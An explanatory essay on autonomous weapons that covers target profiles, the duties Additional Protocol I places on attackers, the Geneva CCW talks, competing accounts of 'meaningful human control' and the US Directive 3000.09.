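# Defining human control over autonomous weapons and finding gaps in the law of armed conflict

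## Weapons that choose their own targets and the law that applies to them

An autonomous weapon selects and strikes targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. The term can cover anything from a naval mine to an armed drone that searches a stretch of front line for targets. States have argued about such weapons in Geneva since 2014. They disagree about which weapons the term covers, how much control a person must keep over them, and whether the law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law (IHL), has gaps. In September 2026 states agreed on a description, but in November they still did not open treaty negotiations. A common explanation for the slow progress, the lack of an agreed definition, therefore needs testing.

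### How a weapon selects a target

An artillery crew fires a shell at a place where someone has judged an enemy position to be. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) calls this applying force to a "where and when", and contrasts it with weapons that apply force to a "what". (Article 36 is a British campaign group named after a treaty article on reviewing new weapons, discussed below.) The user activates a "what" weapon in some area for some length of time. Its sensors take readings, a mechanism or computer compares them with a stored pattern, and the weapon applies force if they match. The user does not know exactly when or where that will happen, and does not always know what the weapon will hit.

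The stored pattern, called the target profile, is the set of sensor readings that the weapon treats as a target. In a landmine it can be as crude as enough weight to press a spring. A typical anti-personnel mine explodes under a weight of more than about 10 kg, and an anti-vehicle mine under more than about 150 kg. The anti-personnel mine is meant for soldiers, but a child or a goat is also heavy enough to set it off. Other weapons use the heat-shape of an armoured vehicle, the sound of a ship or the radar signature of a missile, and the same mismatch between profile and intended target can arise in all of them. If the profile is too narrow, the weapon misses real targets. A Loose profile also covers things nobody meant to attack, so the user has to set stricter limits on where and for how long the weapon runs. The group gives the example of a weapon that homes in on the heat of vehicle engines.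 A commander who wants to destroy tanks with it has to know that civilian lorries also fit the profile.

Weapons that choose their own targets have been in service since at least 1980, when the Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that defends warships at close range, was installed on the USS *Coral Sea*. According to the US Navy's *MK 15* (2021), the gun searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and fires at targets itself, then assesses whether it has destroyed them. Against missiles and aircraft it fires 4,500 rounds a minute, which empties its 1,550-round magazine in about twenty seconds. It targets anti-ship missiles and fast aircraft, and later versions also engage small boats, helicopters and drones. The gun stays on its ship, and few civilian objects approach a warship the way a missile does. These limits help to explain why such weapons have caused relatively little controversy,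 though Article 36 notes that anti-missile systems have had some problematic incidents.

The Russian V2U has fewer such limits. It is a loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that flies over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Its first known combat use was in Ukraine's Sumy region in February 2025, according to the Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). The drone searches for and selects targets with onboard AI, according to Kohanets's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*. It navigates by comparing live camera images with stored photographs of the terrain, which makes it less dependent on the satellite navigation that Ukraine jams. An operator can also take over and fly it by hand, so the same drone can be used as an autonomous weapon or a remotely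 piloted one.

These details come from Ukraine's military intelligence service, which is not a neutral source, and they leave out the most important one. Cranny-Evans (2025), in *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, pointed out that it is unclear what the makers have trained the drone to engage. Without knowing this target profile, outsiders cannot work out which civilian objects might match it. The drone's users may not fully know the profile either, because machine learning spreads it through a trained model, and an engineer cannot write it down like the weight that sets off a mine. Moyes (2019), in *An outline for regulation and national-level questions for analysing policy orientations*, lists this among the things that could make a weapon too complex to control, because commanders would not know what triggers it.

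Ukraine has drones with similar components but describes them differently. *Smart weapons*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, lists autonomous target engagement among the tasks the ministry now gives to algorithms, and adds that a human operator makes the final decision on target selection and engagement. Whether such a drone is an autonomous weapon depends on what the operator decides and when, and a description of the hardware does not show either.

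### What the law requires of attackers

The main written rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the four Geneva Conventions of 1949. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the neutral organization that promotes this body of law, publishes the official text in *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010). No article of the treaty mentions autonomous weapons, but six of its duties matter most for them.

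| Duty | Article | What it requires | Binding on non-parties as custom? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | 48, 51(2), 52 | Attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects | Yes |
| No indiscriminate attacks | 51(4) | Do not launch an attack that has no specific military objective, or use a weapon that the attacker cannot aim at one or whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires | Yes |
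| Proportionality | 51(5)(b), 57(2)(a)(iii) | Do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated | Yes |
| Precautions | 57 | Do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that minimize civilian harm, and call off the attack if it proves unlawful | Yes |
| Protection of the wounded and surrendering | 41 | Do not attack a person who is in enemy hands, is clearly surrendering, or is unconscious or too badly hurt to fight | Yes |
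| Review of new weapons | 36 | Determine, when developing or acquiring a weapon, whether its use would break the law in some or all circumstances | Debated |

Some of the wording matters particularly for a weapon that acts on a target profile. Article 57 places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so it covers what people did before the strike as well as during it. Proportionality depends on the harm the attacker could foresee, so a terrible result does not by itself prove a violation. Article 52(2) ties the definition of a military objective to "the circumstances ruling at the time". A barn that shelters a gun in the morning may no longer be a military objective by the afternoon, and a weapon launched that morning may not detect the change. Article 41 protects anyone whom the attacker recognizes, or in the circumstances should recognize, as out of the fight, but a sensor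 that responds to the heat or outline of a body will not necessarily detect a surrender.

The Protocol also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if they are unsure (Article 50), and it sets up a similar presumption for places such as houses and schools (Article 52(3)). Neither article specifies how much doubt is too much. A soldier can apply these rules without a number, but an engineer needs one to set the confidence level at which a drone attacks.

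As a treaty, the Protocol binds only its parties, of which there were 175 by June 2025, according to the entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel and India never signed. These states still have to follow customary law, the rules that arise from the general practice of states and their belief that the practice is obligatory. The International Court of Justice (1996), the United Nations' court for disputes between states, confirmed in its advisory opinion on nuclear weapons that the fundamental rules of humanitarian law bind all states, whether or not they have ratified the treaties. It found that the parts of the Protocol that wrote down existing custom in 1977 also bind all states.

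*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, treats the rules on the conduct of attacks as generally accepted custom. It reports more doubt about weapons reviews, because lawyers still debate whether Article 36 states a customary duty and few countries are known to carry out reviews regularly. The United States has had a review procedure since 1974, three years before the Protocol existed, so its practice cannot show whether it accepts a duty under the Protocol.

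The Martens clause supplements the specific rules. States first included it in a Hague convention of 1899 and repeated it in Article 1(2) of the Protocol. In cases that no treaty covers, it gives civilians and combatants protection derived from custom, from "the principles of humanity and from the dictates of public conscience". The International Court of Justice considered it an effective means of dealing with rapid change in military technology, but its practical effect is much less certain. Boulanin and colleagues found that some lawyers regard it as an independent source of law, others as part of custom, and others only as moral guidance. Switzerland has argued for a minimum reading, under which conduct is not lawful merely because no treaty explicitly forbids it. A commander still could not work out from this reading what humanity requires of a target profile.

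### The talks in Geneva

The forum for possible new rules is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. They held informal meetings on "lethal autonomous weapon systems", the CCW's name for these weapons, from 2014 to 2016, then handed the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in 2017 and is open to all parties. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the group's mandate from the end of 2023 was to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". That wording let states work on a text while they still disagreed about whether it should become law. Some delegations wanted a binding treaty,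 and others wanted a political declaration or a compilation of existing law and good practice. Others thought no further legal measures were necessary because they considered humanitarian law fully applicable and sufficiently clear.

### Four things people mean by a gap

Much of the case for a treaty depends on the claim that the law has a gap. People use "gap" to describe at least four different situations, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

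In the literal sense, a gap exists when no rule covers the conduct. GIGA (2026), a policy paper from a research institute in Hamburg, claims a gap of this kind, stating that "no binding international law governs their use" and describing a regulatory vacuum. The best guide to how lawyers treat such a claim is the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly had asked the Court whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. The judges first noted that states outlaw weapons by prohibiting them, so a weapon does not need authorization to be lawful. They then looked for a prohibition and found treaties against poison, against nuclear weapons in certain regions and against testing, but none that banned all use of nuclear weapons. They found no ban in customary law either, because a substantial group of states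 still held to deterrence even though the General Assembly had condemned nuclear weapons year after year. The Court concluded, by eleven votes to three, that no comprehensive and universal prohibition existed.

All fourteen judges nonetheless agreed that any use of nuclear weapons had to comply with humanitarian law, even though most of its principles were older than these weapons and the drafters of the Geneva Conventions and the Protocol had left them aside. The Court wrote that the established rules apply to all weapons, "those of the past, those of the present and those of the future". When it tried to apply them, the judges split seven to seven, and the President's casting vote decided the answer. The Court concluded that using nuclear weapons would generally be contrary to the law of armed conflict, but that it could not say whether their use would be lawful or unlawful in an extreme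 case of self-defence, with the survival of a state at stake. The seven who voted against this conclusion held differing views, and three of them had already voted against the finding that no comprehensive ban existed.

The opinion is advisory and does not bind states, but its reasoning is hard to dispute. Nuclear weapons were not outside the law because they were new, and the same reasoning applies to a drone's software. In 2019, the GGE affirmed that humanitarian law continues to apply fully to autonomous weapons. However, no rule forbids or limits these weapons by name. A missing rule in the strict sense is easier to find on peripheral questions. For instance, if weapons review is not a customary duty, a country outside the Protocol may have no obligation to examine a new autonomous weapon before buying it.

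The part of the question that the Court could not answer is closer to an unclear rule, one that applies but does not settle what it requires. The judges complained that the states defending limited nuclear use had never specified what circumstances would justify it. Autonomous weapons raise the same problem on a larger scale, because a ship's gun and a roaming drone have much less in common than two nuclear warheads do. Boulanin and colleagues concluded that humanitarian law does not specify in general what type and degree of human involvement it requires. They traced the disagreement to two readings of the law. Under the first, the law regulates effects, and a military may use any mix of people and machines as long as both the expected and the actual results are lawful. Under the second, the law also requires people to make certain evaluations themselves.

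The two readings give different answers about a weapon that identifies tanks more reliably than a tired soldier does. The first would allow the weapon to verify the target, while the second would not, however good the weapon was, because on that reading Article 57 requires a person's judgement as well as a correct result. Better test data will not settle which reading is right, though it might make the first more attractive. "Meaningful human control", the standard that the campaign group Article 36 proposed in 2013, is one attempt to name what the law or ethics should demand here.

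Another complaint is that a rule is clear but unenforceable, so no one can be held to account for breaking it. The GIGA paper describes an "accountability void" in which programmers, manufacturers and commanders each understand too little of the system to bear the blame. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, applies only to human beings and generally requires knowledge and intent. A commander who expected a drone to hit a tank may have had neither if it hit a bus instead. But the paper overstates the problem when it asserts that the legal frameworks cannot assign responsibility. As Boulanin and colleagues explain, a state is responsible for the wrongful acts of its armed forces and owes full reparation for them, whether or not a court convicts an individual. Getting a state to pay can be difficult, but that problem is much older than autonomous weapons.

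Finally, critics may object to a clear rule because they think it is too permissive. Moyes's outline for regulation, for example, would prohibit every system that uses sensors to identify people as targets. Existing law lets a party to a conflict attack enemy soldiers who have not surrendered or fallen wounded, and no treaty specifically forbids using a sensor to find them. A person who thinks that no machine should pick out human beings to kill is asking for the law to change, and may be right to, but it is a mistake to present that request as the discovery of a gap in the law. The Martens clause complicates this distinction, because if "the principles of humanity" already rule out such weapons, as some opponents hold, the dispute is over an unclear rule after all.

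Whether the law has a gap depends on which problem is meant. If a loitering munition with a target profile for military lorries destroys a farmer's lorry and kills the driver, no rule is missing, because Articles 48, 51 and 52 protect both the driver and the vehicle. The law may well be unclear about whether an officer who launched the drone an hour before it found a target did "everything feasible" to verify its targets. If the officer plainly did not, and no prosecutor can prove intent, enforcement has failed. If the drone had instead killed an enemy driver in an army lorry, there might be no breach, and someone who objected to that strike would be objecting to what the law permits.

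The remedies also differ. States can clarify an unclear rule by agreeing on an interpretation, perhaps without a treaty, while a rule that is too permissive calls for a new prohibition. A new prohibition will do little about enforcement if nobody investigates strikes. The GGE's "no further legal measures" position shows how easily the two sides end up arguing about different gaps. Calling the law fully applicable and sufficiently clear denies that rules are missing or unclear, but it doesn't answer campaigners who object that violations go unpunished or that the law allows too much.

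### Starting from definitions or from obligations

The debate has two main ways of looking for gaps. The definition-first approach settles what an autonomous weapon is, or how much control is sufficient, and then attaches rules to it. The usual reason, given by GIGA, is that autonomy comes in degrees, and without an agreed threshold a regulation may catch weapons that people supervise adequately or miss the most dangerous ones. A ban does need a boundary, because states have to know what they may no longer build. But every government can see which of its own weapons a proposed boundary would catch. Article 36 suspected that some states resisted a broad definition for this reason, while others feared that a narrow and futuristic one would shield existing weapons from scrutiny. The disagreement over definitions may therefore be about which weapons states can keep, in which case better drafting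 will not end it.

The obligation-first approach derives limits on a weapon from the existing duties of the people who plan and order an attack. SIPRI (2020), in a joint study with the ICRC, organized the problem of human control around the questions who, what, when and how. Boulanin and colleagues applied a similar scheme to the law, asking who must do what, when, where and how. They arrived at three general conditions: users must be able to foresee a weapon's effects reliably, limit them as the law requires, and trace them back to the people responsible. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, starts from a single duty, the duty to verify targets. A lawyer can apply this approach to the Phalanx or the V2U without deciding whether either is truly autonomous.

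The approach still requires a rough definition of autonomous weapons, and Boulanin and colleagues begin with a working definition of their own. Where the legal duties are unclear, its conclusions will be unclear too. Because it starts from existing law, it cannot be used to show that the law is too permissive. Anyone who believes that must argue for it on other grounds and then say which weapons a new rule should cover.

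The two approaches can be combined. Article 36's *A structure for regulating 'autonomy' in weapons systems* (2019) proposes rules that do not depend on first defining autonomy or human control. The rules would cover the broad class of weapons that apply force based on sensor readings, banning some and imposing duties on the use of the rest. This mostly postpones the argument over definitions, since states would still have to agree on which weapons to ban.

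## How "meaningful human control" was proposed and what its authors mean by it

In March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Two years earlier his ministry had taken a different position in a doctrine note on unmanned aircraft. The note described a drone that searches an area for a certain type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. Letting the drone fire based on its own sensor data would then be "only a small technical step". The ministry considered this "entirely legal", provided the controlling system had properly assessed distinction, proportionality and the other principles of the law of armed conflict.

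In *Killer Robots* (2013), Article 36 argued that the minister's promise was too vague. Even a fully autonomous weapon has its mission parameters set by someone, so a promise of "human control" alone rules out very little. The group therefore called on the government to "commit to, and elaborate, meaningful human control over individual attacks". Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, note that a work on robotic warfare from 2001–02 had already used the expression, but they credit Article 36 with making it central to the debate.

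Article 36 named three minimum requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why a particular object has been suggested as a target, the aims of the mission and the effects of the weapon. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. One attack may include several objects, but the group held that control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need a new assessment of the target, the surroundings and the likely effects.

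The group was less definite about whether the law already required any of this. It thought there was a strong argument that fully autonomous weapons were incompatible with humanitarian law, but acknowledged that no existing rule explicitly prohibited them or required meaningful human control. It argued that Britain should support a treaty either way. If the government believed such weapons were already unlawful, it should help make that explicit, and if it believed they were lawful, a new rule was needed all the more. People have since used the phrase both to clarify existing law and to call for stricter law, which is one reason they can misunderstand each other.

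### A word left open on purpose

Most of the complaints were about the word "meaningful", but Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for delegates in Geneva, explained that the word mainly signals that the concept still needs a collective definition. They often wrote simply "human control". Moyes is Article 36's managing partner, so this is close to an official account. The paper starts from two premises that Roff and Moyes expected most people to accept. A machine that applies force with no human control at all is unacceptable, and a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, does not really exercise control. States would have to negotiate how much control is adequate, and Roff and Moyes said that the choice would be political.

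UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, likewise treated the phrase as a way to approach the discussion, not as a solution. It also noted that people had begun to drop the last three words of Article 36's formula, "over individual attacks". The omission matters because engineers can exercise a kind of control over a weapon system by designing and testing it well, long before anyone uses it, whereas control over an individual attack requires someone who knows about that attack.

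Article 36 has also made its own idea of meaningful human control more demanding. In a later statement, it called for "legal decision-making and deliberative moral reasoning by human beings for each individual attack", which is much more than adequate information and a positive action. A soldier who returns fire in a stairwell has little time to deliberate, but few people would say that the soldier has lost control of the rifle.

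### Four attempts to say what it means

Roff and Moyes proposed four elements. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, so that a user can find out why it acted as it did. The user should have accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the place where it will operate. A person should act while that information is still current, with some means of intervening in time. People should be accountable to a certain standard. Roff and Moyes left open how much of each element is sufficient, and conceded that this may be difficult to specify.

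They were firmer about the level of command at which people must exercise control. From the duty of precautions in Article 57, they inferred that people must judge each attack at the tactical level, so a general's approval of a campaign is not enough. They worried that autonomy would lead militaries to define "attack" too broadly. If a weapon can search a province for every vehicle of a certain type and strike each one, a military may be tempted to call the whole operation one attack. A commander would then make a single judgement while knowing almost nothing about each strike. They admitted that the law does not specify how long one attack may last or how far apart its targets may be.

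Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, based their analysis on weapons that armed forces already use. They objected to standards that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group that campaigns on military robots, proposed in 2014. ICRAC wanted commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and a way to abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre replied that nobody has had perfect awareness of a distant target since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. Almost no weapon in history has met ICRAC's standard, so applying it would not show what is new about autonomy.

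Horowitz and Scharre's own version has three components. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they are acting lawfully. The weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, give operators effective control over its use. Horowitz and Scharre wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and did not campaign for the phrase. In a statement to that year's meeting in Geneva, CNAS (2015) took no position on whether states should adopt it.

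Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, approached the problem as philosophers. They borrowed a theory of moral responsibility from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people control their actions in the relevant sense if the process behind the action responds to reasons and is truly their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for machines:

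- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. If its users regard the arrival of civilians as a reason to hold fire, the system must hold fire when civilians arrive.
- **Tracing.** It must always be possible to trace the outcome back to at least one human being in the chain of design and operation.

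*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) explains that the tracing condition requires a person who understands what the system can do and appreciates their own moral responsibility for its behaviour. This person also needs the training and technical means to act on that responsibility, so armed forces cannot satisfy the condition just by writing a name on a form.

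Amoroso and Tamburrini, whose study ICRAC published, derived three functions of human control from the main legal and ethical objections to autonomous weapons. A person should act as a fail-safe who stops a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians. Human control should also make it possible to hold someone responsible if an attack by the weapon breaks the law, and ensure that a moral agent, not a machine, makes decisions about people's lives, bodies and property. The amount of control needed depends on the mission, the place and the technology, so they adapted a five-level scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey instead of setting a single standard.

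| Level | Who does what | When Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept it |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| L2 | Software suggests several targets and a person chooses | By default |
| L3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | As an agreed exception, for targets that planners have already chosen, or in places without civilians, such as the high seas |
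| L4 | Software selects and attacks, while a person supervises and can abort | As an agreed exception, for defending occupied sites or vehicles, as the Phalanx gun does |
| L5 | Software selects and attacks on the basis of goals that people set earlier | Never |

States would have to agree internationally on each exception. Features that make a weapon harder to predict, such as loitering, swarming or machine learning, would count in favour of L1 or L2.

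### An operator with five seconds

Suppose software picks out a vehicle in a drone's video, labels it an enemy military lorry and prompts an operator to approve a strike. The operator looks at the image for five seconds and presses the button. Many definitions of autonomous weapons would exclude this arrangement because a person approves each strike. One advantage of the phrase "meaningful human control" is that it covers such cases.

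In the first case, the lorry stands in a depot that headquarters staff chose as a target the day before, after checking the area for civilians. The operator knows this but has not read the file. Horowitz and Scharre would probably be satisfied, because they allow a trained operator to rely on other people's decisions, with each person answering for their own part. The five seconds would not trouble them, since a fighter pilot may have no longer to decide whether to fire at an aircraft visible only on a screen, and they consider the pilot to be in control. Roff and Moyes would be harder to convince, because they hold that a decision at headquarters cannot replace judgement at the tactical level. Someone at that level would need to know enough about the depot to judge this particular strike. Amoroso and Tamburrini would classify the arrangement as L3 and could accept it, provided that states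 had agreed to the exception and the operator could tell whether anything had changed since the planning.

If the drone instead came across the lorry by itself in a town, and the operator knew only what was on the screen, Horowitz and Scharre's answer would depend on what the screen showed. They compare the worst case to a person who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on, firing the weapon without meaningfully controlling it. If the image and the operator's training were enough to judge whether the strike was lawful, the operator would be more like the pilot. Roff and Moyes would ask similar questions, and also whether the operator could find out why the software chose this vehicle. Amoroso and Tamburrini would not accept this level of control however sharp the picture, because the drone is pursuing a target of opportunity among civilians, where they require at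 least L2.

Their scale gives an odd result here. If the software displayed three lorries and the operator chose one in the same five seconds, the arrangement would rise to L2 and meet the default, although the operator would know no more about any of them. Amoroso and Tamburrini separately require training against the habit of trusting machines too readily, displays that a person can understand, and systems that can explain their suggestions. These requirements could rule out such an arrangement, but whether the operator had meaningful control would then depend mostly on them, not on the number of lorries.

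Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would ask whether the whole arrangement of software, staff and procedures would have reacted if a bus had pulled up beside the lorry, and whether anyone in it understood the system well enough to bear responsibility. Pressing the button would not answer either question. The operator may have had too little time to qualify as the responsible person, but a commander or designer might. The depot strike could fail their test if the software ignored new arrivals, and the strike in town could in principle pass with a better system. Their account is therefore the most flexible of the four and probably the hardest for an inspector to apply.

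The four accounts agree that pressing a button by reflex is not enough for meaningful human control. They disagree about whose knowledge counts, whether approving a single suggestion can ever be enough in a town, and whether the operator is the right person to examine.

### Criticisms and replies

Merel Ekelhof, who has studied how armed forces select their targets, objects that the phrase does not account for how militaries plan and approve strikes. For example, Horowitz and Scharre describe planned bombing missions in which lawyers, staff and commanders may have chosen and approved the target before take-off, and the pilot then relies on sensors and computers to find it. Someone who looked only at the pilot would see very little human control over the choice of target, even though many people had exercised it earlier.

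Amoroso and Tamburrini reply to the Dutch government's related "wider loop" position, which holds that commanders can exercise meaningful control at the planning stage. They concede that this may work for targets that planners already know about and can locate. It helps much less with a weapon that loiters for hours and finds its own targets, because the conditions that justified the launch may have changed by the time it strikes. The depot and town examples show that both sides are partly right. Ekelhof's criticism is a strong objection to any test that considers only the final human action before a strike, but planning can provide control only over what planners could foresee.

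The lawyer Shin-Shin Hua argues that more human control can make compliance with the law worse. This could happen if the communications link fails. Russia's Uran-9 combat robot frequently lost its remote control in Syria, according to the law lecturer Masoud Zamani in *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (Lieber Institute, 2025). A rule that made every weapon wait for approval would also be dangerous on a ship with seconds to stop a missile. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept this last point, so they permit L4 for such defences.

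Elsewhere they defend the human fail-safe by arguing that machine-learning systems make strange and sometimes catastrophic errors that a person would easily notice. That argument will weaken if the systems improve. In 2013 Article 36 gave a different argument, which does not depend on how well the technology performs. It argued that weighing civilian deaths against military advantage is a moral judgement with no correct solution for software to find, and that the law draws its force from people who could break the rules and choose to follow them. Someone who accepts this will want a person to decide even if the machine has the better record. Hua's criticism assumes that the purpose of control is compliance, so it does not really address this argument.

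Zamani mainly objects that the phrase has not produced a clear, enforceable standard. He finds two uses of it in the 2013 paper, first as a duty to keep control over attacks and then as a test for which weapons to prohibit. He also examines a list of elements that states gave the UN Secretary-General in 2024, which includes sufficient information, limits on targets, duration and area, and the ability to deactivate the system. A munition that nobody can recall after launch would fail the last of these, even though it is fairly easy to say who launched it. The list also includes the ability to exercise judgement "to the extent required by international humanitarian law". Zamani asks whether this means only the existing rules or new ones as well. If it means only the existing rules, the standard refers readers back to the law it was supposed to clarify. He concludes that the phrase works better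 as a framework for reviewing and designing weapons than as a test for soldiers in combat.

UNIDIR had anticipated part of this complaint, pointing out that humanitarian law already contains terms that its treaties do not define, such as "unnecessary suffering". It suggested that meaningful human control might not need a precise definition either. The comparison shows that a vague standard can be law, but this one may still not restrain anybody, particularly while governments keep their weapons reviews and rules of engagement secret. Article 36 complained that Britain kept both secret.

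Other defenders find the vagueness useful. Amoroso and Tamburrini call it "constructive ambiguity", an idea they credit to the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and the political scientist Elvira Rosert. The wording is loose enough for governments that disagree to accept it as a starting point. It also shifts the discussion from the boundary between automatic and autonomous machines, where it had stalled, to what people ought to do. The diplomatic record gives this view some support. Many states welcomed the concept at the first Geneva meeting in 2014, and by 2018 all five permanent members of the Security Council had agreed that people must stay involved to some extent. Russia did not doubt the need for human control over the machine. China found the phrase "rather general" and wanted it clarified, while the United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment". Perhaps these governments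 would have endorsed human involvement anyway, since doing so commits them to so little.

Horowitz and Scharre had warned that an undefined phrase can seem to resolve a problem while everyone means something different by it. Britain's position shows how this ambiguity can later become an obstacle. Article 36's *UK government*, a news item about the talks planned for 2017, records that the government by then considered working definitions of autonomous weapons and "human control" to be "an essential first step". Article 36 was pleased, because it had been asking Britain for such a definition since 2013. But the phrase was meant to get states past one argument about definitions, and they now also had to argue about what "human control" means.

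### What better drafting could fix

Much of the vagueness is ordinary, and a treaty could fix it. It could specify that human control means control over each attack, and limit how long one attack may last and how large an area it may cover. It could require that an operator see a live image, know what the planners found and have the authority to refuse. It could treat a missile defence gun differently from a drone over a town, as Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest. Governments would bargain hard over the numbers, but they could compromise.

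They cannot do this as easily with the question that divides the two readings of existing law, which is whether a person must make the judgement even when a machine would make fewer mistakes. According to Horowitz and Scharre, some people go further than either reading and treat meaningful human control as an additional requirement, so that a weapon could satisfy every existing rule and still be unlawful. The five-level scale offers a partial compromise, because it lets machines act first against incoming missiles while keeping people in charge of decisions to attack human beings. States that disagree about the principle might still agree to have such a list, but they would then have the same argument about what belongs on it.

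The philosophical account also has this problem. Kozlovski points out that moral reasons, when weighed against each other, do not always favour a single course of action. A commander may be able to spare several soldiers by accepting a somewhat greater risk to a family next door, and reasonable people will disagree about whether to do so. A programmer instructed to track the relevant human reasons still does not know which of them to follow.

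One way to tell the two problems apart is to give two governments all the facts about the strike in town, including what the operator saw and what the software could detect. If they then agree about whether the control was sufficient, clearer wording could have prevented their dispute. If one of them still objects to a flawless strike on an enemy lorry because no person weighed the decision, they disagree about values, and a more exact definition of "meaningful" will make that disagreement easier to see but won't resolve it.

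## The US directive and other national definitions, applied to the same weapons

The United States has never adopted "meaningful human control" as its standard. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued the Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012, a few months before Article 36 began to campaign for the phrase. The directive binds the department's staff but is not a statute. Its definition of an autonomous weapon is one of the broadest that any government uses, but the directive does not ban any of the weapons it covers.

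### What the directive covers

The US Department of Defense's revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" after someone has activated it. Weapons that an operator supervises and can stop also count. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though it may find and track them, determine when to fire and steer itself on the final approach.

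The difference depends on what counts as selecting a target. An operator may select a single object or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a model of tank is not such a group. An officer who sends a missile after the column on the bridge has therefore selected the targets, whereas the missile selects them if it is sent to look for any tank of a certain model. The directive covers both lethal and non-lethal force, but not mines, cyber tools or munitions that an operator guides by hand.

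Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military fields them. At the first stage the officials check that the design leaves room for human judgment and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. They also check that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or ask for new instructions. At the second stage plans are not enough, and the officials need evidence, including tests under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A substantial change to the algorithms, the intended targets or the place of use sends the weapon back through both stages.

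Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attack, provided they fire only at equipment, not at people. The Deputy Secretary can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". Outsiders cannot easily tell how strict the review is, because the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through it, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

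The 2023 revision changed little of this. The original definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted in 2012, referred to intervention "by a human operator". The newer text drops "human", but its glossary defines an operator as a person. Michael Horowitz, who ran the responsible Pentagon office at the time, told Breaking Defense that the update was "not a major policy change" and that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon. Horowitz had analysed meaningful human control with Paul Scharre in 2015. Scharre had led the working group behind the 2012 text, according to the introduction to Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. His role helps to explain why their account of control resembles the Pentagon's.

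### Why Washington prefers "judgment"

The directive's central requirement is that weapons be designed so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 working paper for the GGE, the United States explained why it preferred "judgment" to "control". An operator can control every function of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgment, for instance by unthinkingly approving each strike the weapon recommends. Giving a person less control over a machine may also let it carry out their intention more accurately, as when a missile corrects its own course. The United States also defended the word "appropriate", arguing that no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation.

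Roff and Moyes had made the same point about pressing buttons, so Washington and the campaigners agree on it. They differ in practice over when a person has to decide. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that the directive requires a person to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. Nobody has to approve each target. An officer could therefore satisfy the standard some time before the strike, whereas Article 36 asked for control over every individual attack.

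Even American officers have misread the policy. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said it required a human in the decision cycle to authorize an engagement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, replied that he was wrong.

Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed the reference to judgment but complained that the revision had missed a chance to clear up the ambiguities of 2012. The Arms Control Association likewise noted that the new text did not explain "appropriate levels". The complaint is fair, although the review criteria give the phrase some meaning. A weapon that operated outside its intended area, or whose display its operators could not understand, should fail the review. But the criteria do not limit how long before a strike a person may decide on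 it, and the dispute with the campaigners is largely about this timing.

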